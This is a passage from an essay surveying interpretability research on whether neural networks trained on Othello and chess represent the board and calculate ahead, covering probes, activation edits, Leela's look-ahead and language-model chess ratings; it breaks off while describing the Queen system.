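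Chollet and Brooks care most about whether an ability carries over to new situations. Here too, people provide a more forgiving standard than one might expect. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes work by Bilalić and colleagues on players who specialise in certain openings. These players did about one standard deviation better in positions from their own openings than in positions from others, so a grandmaster outside familiar territory would play only like a master. Some loss of strength is therefore compatible with human-like competence. A network that started making illegal moves in unfamiliar positions would be a different matter, because a grandmaster in an unfamiliar opening still knows how the pieces move. (The recall results for random positions don't bear directly on this, because they measured memory and not play.)

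A system can meet some of these criteria and fail others, as a few examples show:

| System | Represents the position | Uses it to choose | Considers consequences | Handles unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's lookup machine, with a stored reply to every possible list of moves | No | No | No | Never meets one |
| Jones, copying two grandmasters | Possibly | No | No | Only because the grandmasters do |
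| A program that lists the legal moves and picks one at random | Yes | Yes | Only to check legality | Yes |
| A master playing blitz | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, with some loss of strength |
| Deep Blue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Deep Blue passes all four tests, but Searle still denied that it was thinking about chess. Haugeland would also ask whether it was committed to the rules. Both would say it lacks something that the tests would not detect.

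A reasonable requirement for reasoning about a game is that a system use its representation of the position to tell better moves from worse ones, whether by calculation or by recognition. Requiring it to compare consequences before every move would exclude some of the best moves that chess masters play. Legal play alone is not enough. A program that picks legal moves at random uses an accurate board and never breaks a rule, but most people would hesitate to say that it reasons about chess, because it does not distinguish a winning move from a blunder. Success at predicting random legal games can therefore show that a network uses a board, but not that it can tell good moves from bad ones.

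## Whether the network tracks the board and uses it to choose moves

Researchers have most thoroughly tested the first two of the four criteria, which are whether a network represents the position and whether its choice of move depends on that representation. The best-known experiments use Othello-GPT. Othello suits these experiments because a short program can work out the correct board and every legal move from any game record, so experimenters can check the network against the right answers.

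### What the Othello experiment found

An Othello game starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it puts a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. Those enemy discs then change colour. When neither player can move, the player with more discs wins.

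These rules make the colours hard to follow from a list of moves. The list shows which squares are occupied, but it doesn't show the flips. A disc can change colour many times, and whether a move flips it depends on the colours of other discs, which depend on earlier flips.

Li and colleagues used 60 tokens, one for every square except the four that have discs at the start. The version of Othello-GPT they trained on random legal games hardly ever ranked an illegal move first.

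To test whether the network had memorised its games, the researchers trained another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on games outside its training data. It can't have been recalling whole games, but it could have been using a large set of local patterns that also work after C5.

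They then trained 64 probes, one per square, to read from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. They first tried linear probes, which can only add up the activations with fixed weights and compare the totals. These were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. They then tried probes with a hidden layer, which are small neural networks. These were wrong on 1.7% of squares for the trained network, but still about 26% for the untrained one. For the version trained on championship games, the error rate was 9.4% at best.

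### Changing one disc inside the network

To find out whether the network used the board that the probes read, Li and colleagues intervened on one disc at a time. Each edit repeats a small step:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, L is the probe's loss when the desired board counts as the right answer, and α sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent again, but it changes the activations instead of the weights.

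Editing the activations after only one layer wasn't enough, because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier in the record. In one example, the researchers flipped the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the next layer flipped it back. The change persisted when they repeated the edit at each remaining layer.

They scored the result by taking as many of the network's top-ranked squares as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counting the illegal squares among them and the legal ones left out. Across 1,000 cases, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the edited board. After the edits, they averaged 0.12 errors, or about one in every eight cases.

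The researchers also edited the activations to represent 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. The Gradient gives the example of a board with two disconnected blocks of discs. Measured against the legal moves on the edited boards, the network's average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the strongest result in the experiment because no game record leads to such a board, so the network can't have learned which moves usually follow one. The obvious explanation is that its later layers compute the legal moves from the board that its activations represent.

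Li and colleagues used the same kind of edit to find which discs mattered for a prediction. They changed one disc at a time and measured how much the probability of the chosen move fell. Nearly all the discs that mattered to the network trained on random games were those that made the move legal, while many others also mattered to the championship network. Strong players choose moves partly for their effects elsewhere on the board, so using more of the position can help a network predict their choices.

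### Could the probe be working out the board?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* why this experiment did not at first convince her. The probes with a hidden layer learned from the correct boards, which were not in Othello-GPT's training data. If the activations were just a compressed copy of the game record, a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the board from it, and the probe's success would not show that Othello-GPT had done so.

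The original results count against this objection. Probes of the same kind did badly on the untrained network, even though its activations preserve some information about the moves. That comparison isn't decisive, since training might only have made the record of moves easier to read. The edits are stronger evidence. If the activations contained only a record and the probe worked out the board, an edit would substitute a different record, but no legal record exists for an unreachable board.

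Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, gave a more direct answer. They showed that a linear probe could read the board after all if its labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". These are the best accuracies they report:

| Method | Labels | Squares correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest label for that square at that point in the game | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
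| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe is too simple to simulate a game of Othello, so the network must have done most of the computation needed to track the board. Mitchell writes that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove this result, and that it made her rethink her position.

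### Why "mine" and "yours" work better

We can see the difference by following one square, E4, through the first two moves of a game. Black opens with E3, which flips the white disc on E4. White replies with D3, which flips a different disc. Here, "mine" means a disc belonging to the player about to move.

| Position | Player to move | Disc on E4 | Label for E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | White | Yours |
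| After Black plays E3 | White | Black | Yours |
| After White plays D3 | Black | Black | Mine |

Black's move changes the disc's colour, but its label stays the same because the turn changes too. White's move leaves the disc alone, and its label changes. (Some accounts define "mine" by the player who has just moved, which swaps the two labels throughout and makes no other difference.)

A network that codes discs as "mine" and "yours" still has all the information about their colours, but a linear probe can't extract it. Let a be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black whenever a and t are equal. Suppose a linear probe computes the score

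ua + vt + c

where u, v and c are fixed numbers, and a positive score means "black". The two cases in which the disc is black have scores of u + v + c and −u − v + c, which add up to 2c. The two cases in which it is white have u − v + c and −u + v + c, which also add up to 2c. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible.

A probe with a hidden layer can combine a and t, which explains why Li and colleagues needed one. Mitchell's suspicion was therefore partly right, because their probe did some of the computation itself. But it only converted "mine" and "yours" into colours, which takes far less computation than working out the board.

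The relative coding also suits the task, because Othello-GPT has to predict moves for both players and the rules are the same for both. With "mine" and "yours", the network needs only one version of the rule that a move is legal if it traps a line of your discs between the new disc and another of mine, rather than one version for Black and another for White. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, attended to only one player's moves at a time and switched players at every turn.

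The linear coding made edits much simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the repeated gradient steps. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

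### How impressive is a high probe score?

A probe can do quite well on an Othello board even if the network never computes a flip, because many discs still have their original colour. Garg (2026) measured this effect in *How High Is 0.6?*. Simple classifiers that received information about who had placed each disc, but did not simulate the flips, reached about 80% accuracy, which Garg calls the floor. The linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, so although it is well above chance, it gives no evidence that the network computes the flips.

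The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% accuracy against a floor of 81%, covering 92% of the distance between the floor and a perfect score. Garg also trained probes on the placement information and the activations together. Adding the activations raised the accuracy for "mine" and "yours" from 81% to 99% but didn't help for black and white. A classifier that could approximate flips with rules of thumb might raise the floor, so the 92% depends on which classifiers we count as simple. Still, the activations clearly contain a great deal of information about flips that nobody could get from knowing only who played where.

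### A chess network trained on human games

Most of this evidence comes from a network trained on random games. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that the earlier techniques gave poor results on the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games. This left open whether networks form a good representation of the board only when they have a huge supply of artificial data. Karvonen suspected that the human dataset had been too small, and used chess to test this because billions of human games are available online.

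Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello dataset. One had eight layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. They predicted ordinary chess notation one character at a time, so the move Nf3 took three predictions. The larger network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

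The larger network scored 64% against the weakest level of the engine Stockfish, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo. That score corresponds to a rating of about 1400 under the Elo formula. The average rating in the training games was 1690, so the network played worse than the average player whose moves it had learned to predict.

A linear probe on the larger network identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, choosing among 13 possibilities (six kinds of piece for each player, or an empty square). On an untrained network, it identified 74.7%. An accuracy of 99.6% still means an average of one wrong square in every four positions. If the errors were independent, the probe would get the whole board right about 77% of the time.

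To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the game record unchanged. Karvonen then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. Over 5,000 positions, the intervention raised the share of legal moves from about 41% to 92%.

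The edit did more than stop the network from moving the deleted piece. It also led the network to make moves that were possible only if the piece was gone, such as moving a queen to the square where a deleted pawn had stood. After the edit, 14.6% of the network's moves were illegal on the real board and 8% were illegal on the edited one, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the edited board. However, when Karvonen deleted one pawn, the probe's readings of the other pawns also became less distinct.

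The chess network also represented White's skill, which it couldn't have learned from random games. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Knowing how well somebody plays helps to predict their next move, so training encourages such a representation.

Karvonen then took the average activations from games by strong players, subtracted those from games by weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations during play. In games from the normal starting position, this raised the larger network's score against Stockfish slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the difference cut it to 11.9%. The engine's search limit was different in this test, which may be why the unmodified network scored 69.6% here rather than 64%.

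The edit had a much larger effect in games that began with 20 random moves. The network scored 16.7% in these games without the edit and 43.2% with it. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players. The network probably predicted bad moves because the random ones looked like weak play. Performance clearly understated competence here, because the network could play better moves from these positions but its training rewarded it for predicting what weak players would do.

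The piece-deletion test measured only legality, so it shows that the network uses its board to find legal moves, but not that it uses the board to tell good moves from bad ones. It probably does, since it often wins games it has never encountered. A direct test would be to change the board so that a different move is best, then check whether the network's choice changes accordingly.

### Do other language models learn the same thing?

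Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, ranging from GPT-2 to models with about seven billion parameters, such as Mistral and LLaMA-2. After training on the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text often increased the share of illegal moves. After training on 2,000 random games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 49% of the time if it had started from scratch and 74% if it had been pretrained on text.

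Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models to generate two moves in a row. With all the random games, the error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. They treat this as a test of longer-term planning, but finding two legal moves doesn't require a plan. Repeating the one-move prediction should give an error rate below 0.2%, so something else about the two-move task must have made it harder.

Yuan and Søgaard's main test compared the models with one another. They took two models' activations for the same game records, found the linear mapping that best turned one set into the other, and measured how similar the results were. In one version of the test, they found the mapping without information about which activations came from the same record. The similarity scores ranged from about 69% to 97%. They regard these scores as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probe results.

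Yuan and Søgaard's comparison is weaker evidence on the main question. It doesn't test the activations against the true board, so two models that receive the same records could agree because both represent how many moves the players have made, or which squares are occupied, without either working out which discs flip. The models had trained on only 20,000 games. Two of them, Bart and Mistral, reached a similarity of 97% on random games even though each chose an illegal move about a third of the time, so a high score evidently doesn't require an accurate board. Because Yuan and Søgaard didn't edit any activations, the comparison also can't show what the models use to choose moves.

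Seven models of different designs and sizes all learned to make legal moves in the study, so the ability isn't peculiar to one small network. There is also some evidence that the models learn the layout of the board. In Yuan and Søgaard's examples, the square whose representation was closest to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board.

### Many small rules

In mid-2024, a group of students in a training programme created by Nanda investigated how Othello-GPT works out its board. According to Mitchell's summary, they found something much messier than the simplest method, which would be to start with the opening position and apply the rules after each move, as a person would.

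According to the students, the network uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Under one of them, roughly, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should count as "yours". This is often right, because the move to A4 may well have flipped the discs on B4 and C4 by trapping them against a disc on D4. But it can be wrong, for example when D4 is empty. The move then can't have flipped anything along that line, and must have been legal because it flipped discs along another. Other rules have to outweigh the mistake. The students conjecture that the network works out who owns each disc by "aggregating many heuristic rules" rather than by following a single compact procedure.

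An eight-layer transformer can't update the board one move at a time over a 60-move game because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, this would take as many layers as there are moves. They also found that the network represents which discs the latest move flipped, and that editing this information changes its predictions. But the network can't apply those flips to the finished board from the previous move, because that board isn't ready until the late layers. It has to work out each position from the whole record of moves in a few steps, and many rules working in parallel are a natural way to do that.

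Some of the network's predictions may not need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got all 64 squares right. By then most squares are full and a larger share of the empty ones are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet when they edited the network's internal representation of the board in 1,000 late positions, its predictions still changed to match, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

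### Is a collection of rules a world model?

Mitchell compares the network's method to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the movements of the planets. She contrasts it with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that makes questions about the planets easy to answer. She accepts that Othello-GPT's representation of the board affects its moves. But if the students are right, she thinks the representation is neither efficient nor abstract, because the network couldn't easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board. She concludes that there isn't yet strong evidence that language models have abstract world models.

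It is hard to test Othello-GPT fairly on a ten-by-ten board, because it has no tokens for the extra squares and couldn't name a move there even if it had a perfectly general grasp of the rules. Firestone's "species-fair" comparisons are meant to remove this kind of obstacle. A better test of abstraction would be whether the network reuses the same structure for different squares of the ordinary board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) is a step towards such a test. It treats a square and the colour of its disc as distinct concepts, which 64 separate probes do not, and reports that the probes' directions share structure.

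Ptolemy's clumsy system was still a model of the planets, since it represented where they were and predicted where they would be. The probes and edits answer whether a network represents the board, which is a separate question from whether it works out that board elegantly. The students' analysis bears on the second question. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) combines the two answers without contradiction, looking for individual neurons that follow rules in a network that it describes as first updating a board and then using it to predict legal moves.

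The rule about A4 also differs from the local patterns that critics have in mind. It uses a move and two facts about the board to reach a conclusion about the board, much like Hinton's microinferences. Mitchell thinks people probably also combine abstract models with heuristics, though she suspects that our limited memory and energy force us to rely more on abstraction.

The number of rules matters more for reliability. A compact procedure that is right for one position is usually right for all of them. With thousands of rules that correct one another, the wrong ones may determine the output in some rare positions, and good average results wouldn't reveal those errors. Mitchell reasonably expects such systems to be brittle in sufficiently new situations. But the low error rate on unreachable boards shows that at least the last step, from a board to its legal moves, isn't very brittle in Othello-GPT.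 Those edits supplied the board directly, so they didn't test whether the network can work out an unusual board from a record of moves.

### A definition that allows for both

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that makes this dispute easier to settle. Suppose w is the state of the world, α turns it into the data the network receives, and f₁ is the part of the network that turns the data into activations. The network contains a world model if a simple function g can read a simplified description of the world, φ(w), from those activations:

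g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

For Othello, w is the game, α(w) is the record of moves, φ(w) is the board and g is the probe. The researcher has to decide in advance which functions count as simple, for example only linear ones. Otherwise g itself could compute the board, which was Mitchell's original complaint.

They add three conditions, so that a trivial result doesn't count:

- **Learned.** No equally simple function can read the same description directly from the input.
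- **Emergent.** No equally simple function can read it from the output, since the task would then have more or less forced the network to represent it.
- **Causal.** The description has a predictable effect on at least some aspect of the output.

Othello-GPT does well on all three conditions. Garg's comparison supports the first, because simple information about the moves gives only about 81% of the board in terms of "mine" and "yours". The black and white version would fail this condition, since a linear probe on the activations does no better than one on the placement of discs. The second is plausible because many different boards allow the same legal moves, so the output doesn't determine the board. The edits support the third. The three people who proposed the definition all worked on the original Othello experiment, so it is unsurprising that the network fits it, but the network could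 have failed these conditions.

Accurate prediction alone doesn't meet the definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up sequences of moves in a table. Like Block, they look at how a system gets its answers, whereas Vafa and colleagues' formal tests of Othello models measure behaviour. The definition is also minimal, because a network can meet it by representing the current position without working out what would happen after any move.

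Real networks fit the equation only approximately. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg take an approximate fit as evidence of a world model that explains part of a network's behaviour, and they explicitly leave room for heuristics. They cite Othello-GPT as a network that has an internal world model and still relies on "a variety of brittle heuristics". They also distinguish a causal model from a complete one, which would determine the output by itself. A model of the board is nearly complete for random Othello games. It couldn't be complete for Karvonen's chess network, because changing the network's representation of the players' skill changes its moves even when the position stays the same.

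They advise against asking whether a network "understands" its input because they think the question leads to confusion. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), by contrast, uses Othello-GPT as a case study in understanding because the network has learned a hidden model of the board and the rules. The two papers largely agree about what is inside the network. Changing how its activations represent a single disc changes which moves it predicts, and anyone who says the network only strings together moves that tend to follow one another has to explain why.

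## Whether the network calculates ahead, internally or in writing

Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess network use an internal board to find legal moves, but a player can find legal moves without considering what happens next. A transformer might also calculate ahead, either inside one forward pass or, if it is a language model, by writing down possible lines of play before it names a move.

### Strong play without search

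Chess engines get much of their strength from search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without search. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which at 50 milliseconds each took about 24 years of computing time.

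They trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters on these estimates. Given a position and a legal move, the network predicts how Stockfish would rate the move. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. This usually takes about thirty forward passes, and no pass uses the result of another.

The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, most of which require a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memory can't explain the result. Against other programs, the network's rating was 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be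 comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

The network could switch from one winning line to another without completing either, a weakness we would expect in a player that judges moves well but has no plan. The training data counted every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three scored no higher than a mate in five. To prevent the switching, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five were almost certain to win.

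Good play of this kind doesn't establish that the network calculates. Stockfish had already searched ahead to make the estimates, and the network might have learned to recognise which moves tend to get high ones. Among small networks with the same number of parameters, those with 16 layers solved 81.3% of puzzles and those with two layers solved 54.7%. This could be because calculation needs several layers. But more layers could also help a network recognise more complicated patterns, and networks with four layers did worse than those with two.

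### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for calculation in the activations of Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on AlphaZero's design. Leela normally combines a network with a search program, but they studied the network alone. It receives the current board, treats each square as a token and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Without search, its rating on Lichess is over 2600.

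The researchers wanted positions that a natural-looking guess was unlikely to solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, and kept those that Leela itself solved, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move works only because of the rook move that follows, so if Leela calculates here, it should represent the rook move before White has played anything.

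For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, in a way that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position. The square where the follow-up move would land (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential of the other 61 squares produced an average reduction of only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

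This information reaches the first move partly through one attention head in layer 12, which often carries information from the follow-up move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Cutting just the connection between those two squares lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

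Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the follow-up move's landing square, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. So Leela seems to use these heads to work out what the piece could do after it had moved. A simple probe also identified the follow-up move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

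These experiments provide the evidence asked for earlier by showing that the network represents a later move and that interfering with that representation changes its choice. But they followed only one line of play, so they couldn't show whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that it does. When Cruz altered the squares that mattered to one line of play, Leela often switched to another. Cruz also found traces of the seventh half-move (the player's own fourth move), although the probe for it was not very accurate.

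The mechanism varied a good deal between types of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the follow-up went to a different square. The opponent's replies had little direct effect on Leela's choice, though probes could find some information about them. A person would normally check the reply, so this is odd if Leela calculates as a person does. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

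### Calculation or longer patterns

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, suggests instead that the network could learn a knight sacrifice followed by a rook mate as a single pattern several moves long. It would recognise the pattern when the right pieces can reach the right squares. The network might need many examples to learn such a pattern, whereas a general method of calculation would also work in unusual positions.

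The author tested this with composed problems, artificial positions that chess composers design to be hard to guess, and kept 1,895 that had just one winning move. Leela's network also estimates the chance of winning. If it had picked the first move by calculating a forced mate, its estimate should have been close to 100%. Leela got the first move right in slightly more than half of the problems, but when it solved a mate, its estimate was typically only about 40%, compared with about 30% for mates it missed. It also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, the opposite of what we would expect from a player who had to calculate every move.

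A researcher on the look-ahead study replied that the problems were probably too hard, so Leela often got the first move right because it looked natural. To avoid this, the researchers had removed puzzles that a weaker network could solve. The researcher also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The post's author accepts that the results fit a mixture of patterns and look-ahead.

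A mixed reading of the evidence seems best. The composed problems suggest that any look-ahead Leela does is unreliable in positions unlike those from normal games, but they don't provide another explanation for the effect of interfering with the square of one future move. The experiments leave it uncertain whether Leela updates an imagined board after each move, which is what chess players usually mean by calculation.

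### Correct moves that the last layers reject

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. In their tournament, the full network was rated 2268, and a version without the last layer was rated 1670. Yet in many puzzles an earlier layer ranked the right move first and a later layer replaced it. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

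The network still looked ahead on the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers repeated the earlier experiments on them, the square of the follow-up move again had an outsized effect, and probes could again read the move. But 87.3% of the correct lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions, was overriding the calculation.

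To test this, they edited the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit led the network to solve 519 that it had missed before and miss 129 that it had solved. They also took the search that produces Leela's training targets and ran it on the forgotten puzzles, where it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. So training would have rewarded the right answer if these positions had come up. A wrong move in one of them is therefore poor evidence that the network didn't look ahead.

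### What carries over to models trained on records

Neither network is a next-move predictor in the strict sense. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on an engine's evaluations, and Leela learned from self-play in which a search program chose the moves. Both received the board as input, so neither had to work out the current position first. These networks are therefore evidence of what a transformer can do in one pass, but they don't show what it learns from move records.

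The findings on Leela weaken one argument for the imitation view. Leela learns its move probabilities with the same kind of loss as next-token prediction, but the target is how often a search program examined each move. Training a network to match a distribution over moves therefore doesn't prevent it from learning to look ahead. Whether it learns to do so depends on whether looking ahead improves the match.

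When a model learns to predict human games, how much it gains from calculating ahead depends on the players. If many of them would find a certain sacrifice, the model benefits from recognising that it works. But the players in Karvonen's data must have missed many such moves, so calculating would help a model trained on it less than it helped Leela.

In Ruoss and colleagues' comparison, the strongest model playing from move records was GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that received each game in ordinary chess notation. It had a rating of 1755 against programs and solved 66.5% of the puzzles, more than the 56.1% that AlphaZero's move-choosing network solved without search. It gave its moves without written reasoning. It had also learned from general text and instructions, and it could have solved the puzzles by recognising patterns, so its score doesn't show that it looked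 ahead.

Jenner and colleagues leave open whether language models use anything like Leela's mechanism. They cite earlier work by Pal and colleagues, who could partly predict a language model's later tokens from its activations but did not focus on whether this information affected the current token. Repeating the Leela experiments on a network like Karvonen's would test the question much more directly.

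### How well language models play when they write first

A language model that writes down lines of play comes closer to what Hinton called rational inference, because the calculation no longer has to fit into one forward pass.

Early results with such models were poor. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models against an opponent that chose its moves at random, and many struggled to finish games or win consistently. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 models beat Maia-1100, a network trained to predict the moves of human amateurs.

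More recent models are considerably stronger. The newest ratings come from *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026). Each model played 32 games against eight engines of different strengths, with its reasoning effort set to high. On the Lichess scale, Gemini-3.1-Pro was rated 2201, GPT-5.6-Sol 2071 and the smaller GPT-5.6-Luna 1822. With so few games, the gap between Gemini and Sol could be chance. The median FIDE Master, a title two ranks below grandmaster, is rated 2470 on the same scale.

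As of July 2026, the best language model on ChessBench still forfeited up to 8.5% of its games by making an illegal move, and some weaker models forfeited up to about a third. If a game lasts 40 moves and one illegal move loses it, 8.5% of games means about one illegal move in 450. Karvonen's small network makes illegal moves at roughly the same rate, though it plays far worse. A person who knows the rules would rarely make an illegal move with the board in view.

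Writing more doesn't guarantee better moves. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, gave language models 900 puzzles and asked only for the first move. GPT-5 got 76.7% right and wrote about 12,000 tokens per puzzle, while Gemini 3 Pro got 75.4% with about 3,200. A chat version of GPT-5 got 38.3% with about 900 tokens, but a version of DeepSeek-R1 got 14.6% with more than 14,000. These models differ in many ways, so tests that vary one model's reasoning effort, including those in random positions, better show what the writing contributes.

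### Training a model to give reasons

In *Reasoning Through Chess*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2025) studied what a general language model learns when trained to reason about chess. They started with Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a small model that was very bad at the game. It received the board as a text diagram, so it didn't have to track the position from a list of moves. They first fine-tuned it on chess examples to imitate. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and they rewarded good answers without checking whether the reasoning was true.

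Before training, only 8% of the model's moves were legal. For the best version, fine-tuning raised this to 54% and reinforcement learning to 98%. The average quality of its moves also rose, from 0.56 to 0.83 on a scale where 0 is the worst legal move and 1 is the best. The model still did poorly in full games against o3, perhaps because its training focused on later stages of the game.

The fine-tuning examples greatly affected whether the reasons matched the moves. Some gave only the best move, while others gave the best line of play for four to six half-moves and the resulting change in an engine's evaluation. The researchers used a language model to grade the written reasoning from 1 to 10, averaging scores for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness (whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer).

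| Main fine-tuning examples | Legal moves | Average move quality | Reasoning score before reinforcement learning | Reasoning score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 98% | 0.82 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Best line | 93% | 0.75 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Best move, then best line | 98% | 0.83 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The model trained mainly on best moves improved at chess, but it often discussed the position and then gave a good move that its discussion didn't support. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it had a strong hidden ability to find moves but a weak ability to put its reasoning into words, and may have been trying to rationalise a move it had in effect already chosen. If so, the model found the move mostly inside its forward passes, and the written discussion contributed little.

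Even when a model's written reasons match its move, they may not have produced it, because the model could be justifying a choice it was going to make anyway. The grader read only the text, so its scores can't show whether changing the reasoning would have changed the move.

Tang and colleagues went further in supplying the reasons, training their model, C1, on about 39,000 written explanations of puzzle solutions. Stockfish found the best line for each puzzle, and a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, explained it. The researchers told Gemini to write as if it didn't know the solution and was discovering it, a technique they call "Feigned Discovery Prompting". In a smaller trial, C1 solved 20.1% of the puzzles when trained on explanations that feigned discovery and 16.3% when trained on explanations that didn't.

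C1 has only four billion parameters, and the model it started from solved almost none of the puzzles. It reached 40.9% after fine-tuning and 48.1% after reinforcement learning, writing fewer than 200 tokens per puzzle. But its score on the hardest puzzles fell from 26% to 22% after reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues think the explanations of hard puzzles may not have captured the logic of the solutions, which is a risk when someone writes the reasons after learning the answer.

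C1's skill was also narrow. It learned from puzzles, and its prompts listed every piece and every legal move. When Bhaskar and colleagues tested it in full games against their eight engines, it lost all 32 games. The weakest engine was rated 1978, so the losses don't show exactly how weak C1 is, but most people would have expected better results from its puzzle score.

### Queen: finding a move and explaining it

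Bhaskar and colleagues' paper is mainly about Queen, a system that plays better than the leading language models they tested and explains its moves in English. Queen combines a small general language model with a version of Leela's network. Leela processes the board, and newly trained connections give the language model access to activations from all of Leela's layers.

The researchers built it in stages:

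1. They trained the connections to answer questions about positions, such as which pieces could give check. Some questions supplied up to eight moves and asked about the position that would follow.
2. They fine-tuned the system on several thousand explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol.
3. They had the system suggest three moves in a position and explain the position after each one. Another language model combined these explanations into one for the original position, and the system learned from the combined versions whose lines of play Stockfish judged to be better than its own.

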